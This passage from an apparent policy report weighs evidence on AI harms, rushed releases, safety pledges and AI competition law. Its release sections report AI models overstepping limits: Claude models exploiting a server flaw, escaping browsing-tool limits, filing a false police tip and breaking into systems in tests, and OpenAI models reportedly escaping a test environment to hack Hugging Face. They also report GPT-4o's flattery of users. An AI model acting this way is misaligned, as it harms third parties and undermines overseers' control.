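Even exact counts would not show that ChatGPT causes crises. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each period of planning lasted one week, about 0.03 percent of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, far below OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent. If it lasted six weeks, the share would be about 0.16 percent, close to OpenAI's figure. The comparison is also imperfect because ChatGPT's users live in many countries and differ in age from the adults surveyed. Even if the rate among users were unusually high, the reason could be that people in distress seek out a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour.

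OpenAI could learn more about cause and effect from its own records. It could track people from before they became heavy users, or introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare them with the rest.

The disclosure is more informative about how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the reply OpenAI wanted in 27 percent of hard test conversations about mental health, and the updated version did so in 92 percent. The score rose from 77 to 91 percent on suicide and self-harm, and from 50 to 97 percent on emotional reliance. OpenAI built the newer tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so these scores understate how well the old version did in ordinary use. The company estimates that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations fell by 65 to 80 percent, but it doesn't say how common they were to begin with. Clinicians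 who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI made these improvements about two months after the August version. It added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models only then, when ChatGPT already had around 800 million weekly users. This is fairly good evidence that the company released earlier models without checking for problems it could reduce. OpenAI did use data from real conversations to work out what to test for, which fits Gans's argument that people discover some harms only through use. But it could probably have collected such data from far fewer people.

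### Counts of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news articles and submissions from the public. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, a record and 56 percent more than for 2023.

An increase like that could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists gave it more attention. ChatGPT's weekly users grew fivefold between late 2023 and March 2025, when they reached 500 million, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. So incidents per user may well have fallen. But the database also covers self-driving cars, facial recognition and other systems, and nobody knows how many people used these systems in total.

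Reporting is uneven as well. Reporters are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about an obscure program that a benefits office uses to reject claims, and more likely to hear about a death than about a year of growing isolation. The database may count a single fake image and an app that produced thousands of them as one incident each. A lawsuit or a widely read article can also prompt people to report older cases.

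OpenAI's figures show how much such databases miss. The company flagged more than a million people in a single week for signs of suicidal planning, and almost none of those conversations will appear in a newspaper. ChatGPT may have done no harm in most of them, but outsiders cannot identify the ones where it did. Incident databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they are a poor guide to whether failures are becoming more common.

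### Young workers in American payroll records

The most prominent evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll provider, for 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

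Between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. To find the shortfall, the study compares where employment in exposed jobs stands with where it would stand if it had grown at the same rate as in the others:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19, or 19 percent

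The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people for these jobs and have not dismissed more of them, and base pay has barely changed.

Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more to help with their own work. This distinction is based on Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude, so it reflects how one company's customers use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through years of practice, which would explain why beginners fare worse.

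They found much the same gap after leaving out technology companies, and after adjusting for remote work and for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Adjusting for education or using a different data source changed the gap more. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so its figures differ slightly from the 19 percent.

| Source and period, workers aged 22 to 25 | Employment gap |
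|---|---|
| Payroll records, November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 points |
| The same, adjusted for education | 9 points |
| Payroll records, 2022 to 2024 | 13 points |
| National household survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points |

The 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero, given the survey's margin of error. That is the most serious reason for doubt, because the payroll sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole country. It is harder to decide whether to adjust for education. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so the adjustment may remove the effects of disrupted schooling during the pandemic or part of AI's own effect.

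Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI boomed in 2020 relative to other jobs, then fell by about 30 points. About 13 of those points returned it to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022. A return to normal can't explain the continued decline since then. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

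### Studies that find little effect

If AI caused the decline, it should be steepest in firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard checked this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of people's jobs and pay. Their survey in late 2024 covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and journalism.

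Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Chatbot users earned about as much and worked about as many hours as comparable non-users, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

Lack of use does not explain the missing effect on pay and hours. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own versions and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had tried them and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers were reorganising work long before any change in pay or hours.

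The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. A firm that uses no AI might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, or because it is losing customers to firms that use AI. The comparison would then miss part of AI's effect. Still, the Danish result is a good reason not to blame AI for every decline in an exposed occupation.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares US unemployment through August 2026 among graduates aged 22 to 25 with that among older graduates and young people without degrees. It focuses on the summer, when each year's graduates look for work. Unemployment among the young graduates did not spike in 2026. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not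 rise significantly either.

This result is compatible with the payroll gap, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a warehouse instead is not unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. On present evidence, young people entering exposed occupations probably have a harder time than they did in 2022, and AI may be part of the reason. These records show no loss for most other workers.

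### Productivity and labour's share of income

If firms were replacing many workers with AI while producing as much as before, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that organisations change slowly, but it doesn't show that AI is useless.

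Labour's share of income has moved in the direction that people who worry about AI expect. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (The figure of about 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues use is a different measure. Such measures usually count part of what self-employed people earn.)

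Little of the fall in labour's share should be attributed to the job losses in the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample and earn less than average, and the study found little change in pay for anyone. A boom in profits would also lower labour's share, even if AI had replaced no workers. The fall is a reason to watch who gains from AI, but it doesn't prove that AI caused employees to lose income.

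### Outages and dependence on a few suppliers

Rapid adoption also makes many people dependent on the same services at once. Three outages illustrate different ways in which those services can fail.

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products went down for about four hours after the company installed new monitoring software that overloaded its systems. Two weeks later, they failed again because a data centre belonging to OpenAI's cloud provider lost power. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude.

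A business can protect itself from the first kind of failure by paying for a second supplier. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1 percent of the time and fail independently, each will be down for about 88 hours a year, but both will be down together for less than an hour. This calculation can be too optimistic, as the Cloudflare outage shows, because two rival chatbots that share a cloud provider or a network service can fail at the same moment. A customer may not know what they share. Using three families of models, as most enterprises in Messer's figures do, therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

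Access can also end for non-technical reasons, as it did when the US export order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The OECD warns that countries without strong AI developers of their own are exposed to disruptions, export controls, conflicts between regulators and price rises. It expects these countries to become more productive by using foreign AI, but to earn little of the profit from building it.

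None of these three outages lasted a full day, and for most users they were an inconvenience, so they are weak evidence of serious harm so far. But an outage does more harm when people can no longer do the work without the service, and that dependence grows with time even if outages don't become more frequent. A law firm that loses its chatbot for an afternoon can go back to drafting by hand, as long as it still employs people who know how.

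### What people want from AI companies

In two surveys conducted in the second half of 2024 and published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent of the adults and 55 percent of the experts answered "not too much" or "none at all". In addition, 58 percent of the adults and 56 percent of the experts were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Pew found the experts through the programmes of AI conferences.

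In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more directly about speed, giving 3,128 US adults a choice between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, and about one in ten chose speed. The question mentioned slower development only in the abstract, and fewer people might have chosen the rules if Gallup had asked about waiting longer for a new cancer drug.

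The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, got a similar result in a poll of 2,000 US adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent said that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it has been shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. "Until it is safe" is an easy condition to agree with, so the poll is better evidence of how few people want an unregulated race than of how long they would be willing to wait.

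Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. None of these surveys asked people to choose between particular laws, so politicians can cite them in support of either a licence for developers or a disclosure rule.

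### Where fears and measured harms diverge

The gap between public fear of AI and its measured effects is widest for jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll of about 1,400 US adults in March 2026, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year before. In Pew's surveys, 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of the experts. The payroll study finds no widespread displacement after three and a half years, but that period is too short to refute a 20-year prediction.

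Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worrying that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years even without a recession. They find no such rise in their data. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", but the payroll study does not support that claim for beginners. Amodei, Altman and Huang all lead companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on.

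People also expect more damage to relationships than researchers have measured. In a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, half said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 percent said it would make them better. The month-long trials found small effects or none for most users. Those trials were too small to detect rare harms, and OpenAI's figures suggest that a very small share of users, amounting to more than a million people, may be in serious trouble.

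Distrust of the companies has not stopped people from using their products. An employee may use a chatbot because the employer expects it, and nobody can slow the industry by cancelling one subscription, so 1.2 billion weekly users are not evidence that the public approves of the pace of deployment.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks payroll data as new figures come in, so the public won't have to wait 20 years for better evidence on jobs. The group to watch is workers aged 26 to 30. Their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 5 to 7 points behind their employment in the least exposed ones, depending on the sample, and only the larger figure is statistically significant. If that gap widens as it did for younger workers, it will be harder to describe AI as a problem only for beginners.

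## Releases that caused harm and releases that were held back

For a few releases, company statements, court papers and regulators' notices at least partly show what the company knew when it released the product and whether waiting would have helped. Surveys and payroll records can't show these things.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, then its main model. Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated tests of ability and safety, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The trial users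 liked the model, and OpenAI released it even though some of the staff testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them into impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

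OpenAI blames its own judgement and mentions no deadline or competitor. Another week of the same tests would probably have found nothing, since the results already looked good, but a week spent writing a test for flattery might have caught the problem. OpenAI had a reason to take that week because some staff felt uneasy. The company promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, but it did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until that October.

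### Grok's sexualised images of real people

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 X made it easy for users to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. According to DIGIT, Grok also had a "spicy mode" that would put people in revealing clothes and sexualised poses but would not undress them completely. Little is public about what X checked beforehand. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026).

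People used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. DIGIT reports that the French non-profit AI Forensics found images of people under 18, including some under five. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

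Reports that Grok was creating intimate images of people first appeared in late 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. X first limited the tool to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok, and the European Commission called the limit unsatisfactory, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating such images. A Commission official was still not convinced when the EU opened its own inquiry later that month, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both investigations were still open on 30 March, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026).

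X's internal timetable is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it rushed. But apps that undress people in photographs had caused scandals for years, and an afternoon of testing could have revealed this fault. Once regulators objected, X introduced restrictions within about three weeks, which suggests that it could have had them ready at launch. The problem therefore seems more likely to have come from X's decision about what to allow than from a lack of time.

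### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in chatbots. By early 2026 no court had found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths. A judge who lets a case proceed assumes for the moment that the family's allegations are true, and a settlement ends the case without a ruling on whether they are.

Character.AI opened its service to the public in September 2022. Users, many of them teenagers, could talk to invented characters for hours. There is little public record of what the company tested before the release. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer had said he wanted to push the technology ahead fast and not wait five years until all its problems were solved. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in February of that year. She alleged that he had become dependent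 on a character that drew him into a sexual and emotional relationship, and that the company had knowingly designed a product dangerous for children.

Character.AI denied the claims. On the day Garcia sued, about two years after opening the service, it announced new protections for minors. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead in May 2025, and the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and was also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others. Shazeer's remark is good evidence that the company valued speed, but it can't show that a slower launch would have saved Setzer, and because of the settlement, no jury will consider that question.

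The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and argued in court that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. In August 2026, more than two years after releasing GPT-4o, it released a version of ChatGPT designed for teenagers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*).

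Raine's parents also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a rival model from Google. There is some independent support for this in a July 2024 Washington Post report, based on interviews with people at the company. It said that staff had about a week to test for catastrophic risks and that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI conceded that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners.

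The hurried tests, however, covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so more time for them would not have revealed how the model behaved over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager. To connect the haste with the death, the family would have to show that OpenAI would have looked for this problem if it had delayed the release. That is plausible, because ChatGPT's replies in such conversations improved within about two months of OpenAI starting to work on them.

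### Claude's actions on real websites

Some harm occurs before a model is released. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude models did on the open internet while the company was testing them or using them internally. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, accessed data restricted by a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to escape the limits on its browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form.

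On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in an unsolved murder case, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The only check that Anthropic has described is its instructions to the model, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

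Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. By luck, the police department's system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House described them as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

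There is no public evidence that a launch date or a competitor caused the incident. But Anthropic had let its models act on live websites before it could reliably see what they were doing there. OpenAI noticed within days that an update had made its model flatter users because millions of people were reading the answers, whereas nobody was reading Claude's. A staged release would not have prevented the false tip, because it limits what customers can do with a model, not what the developer does with it.

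### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The race models predict that competition will make developers cut safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation may well make it more efficient to test for problems that testers already know how to measure, but it is less reassuring about problems they have yet to discover.

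OpenAI also changed its written policy that month to say it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce that it was doing so.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer quotes the promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in those circumstances. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

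Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the results were no longer reassuring, but they did not prove that the models were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such studies finish. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company could not meet some of the stricter requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection against theft by spies "currently not possible".

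Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had contributed to the decision, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This argument is consistent with the theory, and Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that competition had affected its safety policy. But the third reason, the lack of necessary safeguards, is a strange one for withdrawing a promise to pause, because that is when the promise matters most. The arguments about competition were also familiar in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

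The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals that the company will grade itself on. It also requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the dangers than before but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of them. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

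Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers work on AI safety and others want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is evidence that the company has lost trust, but it adds little to what was already known about how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

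OpenAI has slowed down at least once despite competition. In July 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while it added controls. OpenAI also said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. But the break-in was public, and it's harder to know whether OpenAI would do the same after a warning that only its staff had seen.

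### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts.

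Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before criminals had a model of similar strength. Restricting access almost certainly kept the model from many people who would have misused it, though nobody can measure how many attacks it prevented. Within weeks, however, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised users had gained access to the model through one of Anthropic's contractors.

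A head start of this kind lasts only until someone else releases an equally capable model. If the best open-weight models trail by about three months, as Raschka found in December 2026, defenders have roughly that long. Large technology firms can repair a great deal of software in that time, but a hospital running old equipment may not have installed the repairs.

Anthropic alone chose the recipients. JPMorgan Chase could look for security flaws in its systems with a tool that most other banks did not have. Amazon and Google, two of the partners, are also Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders and main suppliers of computing power. There was good reason to include them, because a flaw in their software would affect billions of people. But a company that wanted to reward its business allies would have chosen much the same partners, and outsiders could not appeal the decision.

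In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects to such arrangements in general, though he does not discuss Mythos Preview. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he criticizes what he calls a "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work with the best models and what research they may do.

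Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski thinks the company's deeper mistake was assuming the decision was its to make. The episode supports his argument better than Mythos Preview would, because the policy protected Anthropic's business at least as obviously as it protected the public.

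Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. He says medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a "research commons", funded publicly and by philanthropy, where independent scientists could work with frontier models, though he concedes that its budget would never match those of the largest laboratories.

The safety reply is that publishing a software flaw is riskier than publishing the cause of a plane crash. Crash findings seldom help anyone cause another crash, but when a model finds a hole in a web browser, anyone who learns of it can use it until the maker repairs it. This is a strong argument for limiting access at first, but not for letting the seller choose who gets it. Independent researchers could have access under the same conditions as a bank, and Konwinski's proposal is compatible with vetting them.

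Amodei has answered a similar charge from the investor Gavin Baker and from David Sacks. According to Kahn, Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because companies need so much computing power to train and run it. He adds that open-weight models solve only part of the problem, since they need computing power too, and that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller developers. Sacks replied that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

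In his policy essay, Amodei calls Mythos Preview proof that AI models have become tools of national strategic consequence. He proposes giving officials the power to block releases, which would let them stop a company from selling a dangerous model. But the company might still decide alone which banks or laboratories received the model under a restricted release.

Governments could draw up the list themselves, but they have interests of their own. Kahn reports that after the US export order against Anthropic in June 2026, the British government began to study how much losing the best American models would harm its economy and security. A British company is no better off if Washington shuts it out than if Anthropic does. Publishing the criteria and having an independent body hear appeals would answer more of Konwinski's objection than having a ministry make the same decision in private.

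### How often releases go wrong

Most of these cases are well documented because someone was hurt or a company was embarrassed, so they are a poor sample for judging whether haste causes harm. If companies hurry 80 of every 100 releases and haste makes no difference, about 80 percent of the harmful releases will still be hurried. To detect an effect, a researcher would have to compare how often hurried and careful releases cause harm, which requires records of the releases that did no harm.

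In its account of the April update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five, OpenAI withdrew 20 percent of them. With so few updates, the long-run failure rate could be anything from under 1 percent to about 70 percent, and the other four may have had faults that nobody noticed.

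Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, more serious than the false police tip, in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them, or one in 47,000, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that this search missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which puts the rate for the four cases at about one in 120 million.

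The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, but Claude had not become safer. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so a break-in was hardly possible in them. All four cases came from tests by a single outside partner, which had connected Claude to the internet by mistake while telling it that it was in a simulation. The number of break-ins therefore depended heavily on how often that mistake occurred, and another developer with an equally well-behaved model could have a very different rate.

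Cases in which holding back a release prevented harm are even harder to count. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation and spam. It released the model in stages and published the full version nine months later, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

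## Competition law and its record in AI so far

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits how companies gain market power and what they do with it. Being large is legal, so officials usually have to show that a merger would harm competition or that a dominant company has abused its position before they can act. Their four main tools are reviewing mergers, banning companies from using one product to push another, making them open their products to rivals, and forcing them to sell a business.

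### Merger review

In a merger review, officials try to predict whether a purchase would harm competition and may block it or attach conditions. Its clearest success in AI chips came before ChatGPT. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs much of the chip industry licenses, for $40 billion. The FTC sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's designs to hold back competing chipmakers, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later.

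Companies have since found ways to get a start-up's people and technology without buying it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal, its largest until then, to license designs from the chip start-up Groq and hire its founder and other leaders. US law requires companies to notify the government of large purchases and wait before completing them, but a non-exclusive licence and some job offers don't usually count as a purchase. In March 2026 two senators asked Nvidia whether it was trying to avoid antitrust law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the US Justice Department was examining the same question by September.

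Officials can review such deals if their law defines a merger broadly enough. In 2024 the British competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but it cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

An investment can also give a company influence over a developer. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide documents, so its staff saw terms that were not public. The cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue or profits, some consultation rights, and access to confidential information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $10 billion and requires the developer to spend 60 percent of it on the company's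 cloud services, $6 billion comes back as sales.

The staff warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and harder for the partners to change cloud providers. The second risk now looks smaller, since both OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from several providers. The report was a study, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law or change any contracts.

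### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models and data. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

The main concern is foreclosure. Nvidia could use the website to steer developers towards its own chips without banning rival ones. It could feature models tuned for its chips, or take longer to fix faults that affect AMD's. Developers who then built their products around CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, would find it costly to switch to another chip.

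Nvidia would risk little income from the website itself. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, and Nvidia is paying about 86 times that for the company. If steering added $1 billion to Nvidia's chip profits, Nvidia would still gain overall even if Hugging Face lost all its revenue.

But Nvidia also has a reason to keep Hugging Face popular, because people who download open-weight models need chips to run them. If Nvidia treated developers badly, they could copy most of the models to another site. The European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, accepted a similar argument in 2018 when it approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the leading site for sharing software code. It concluded that Microsoft had no incentive to undermine GitHub's openness. The argument is good evidence that Nvidia won't close Hugging Face to rivals, but weaker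 evidence against subtle favouritism, which developers might not notice.

The Justice Department has been asking whether acquiring Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, Stan writes, citing Reuters. A wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, is also under way. According to 鲍's Chinese summary of the Reuters story, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. These inquiries don't prove wrongdoing, and many like them end without a lawsuit.

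Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to let it work with other companies' chips, clouds and models. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this pledge will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews. A competition authority could make the promise a binding condition, but it would first have to define "open". It could easily check whether AMD's chips work with the site. Requiring them to work as well as Nvidia's on the day a new model appears would help AMD much more, but the authority would need engineers to enforce that.

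The European Commission may not be able to review the deal. EU law normally requires at least two of the companies involved to have annual sales of more than €250 million each in the EU, and Hugging Face has sales of about €130 million worldwide. An alternative test lowers the figure to €100 million, but Hugging Face would have to make more than three-quarters of its sales in the EU to meet it. These thresholds spare officials from examining thousands of small deals, but sales are a poor measure of the importance of a website that gives away most of its services.

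Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. They fear that Europe could replace its dependence on a few companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips.

### Why the Run:ai case matters

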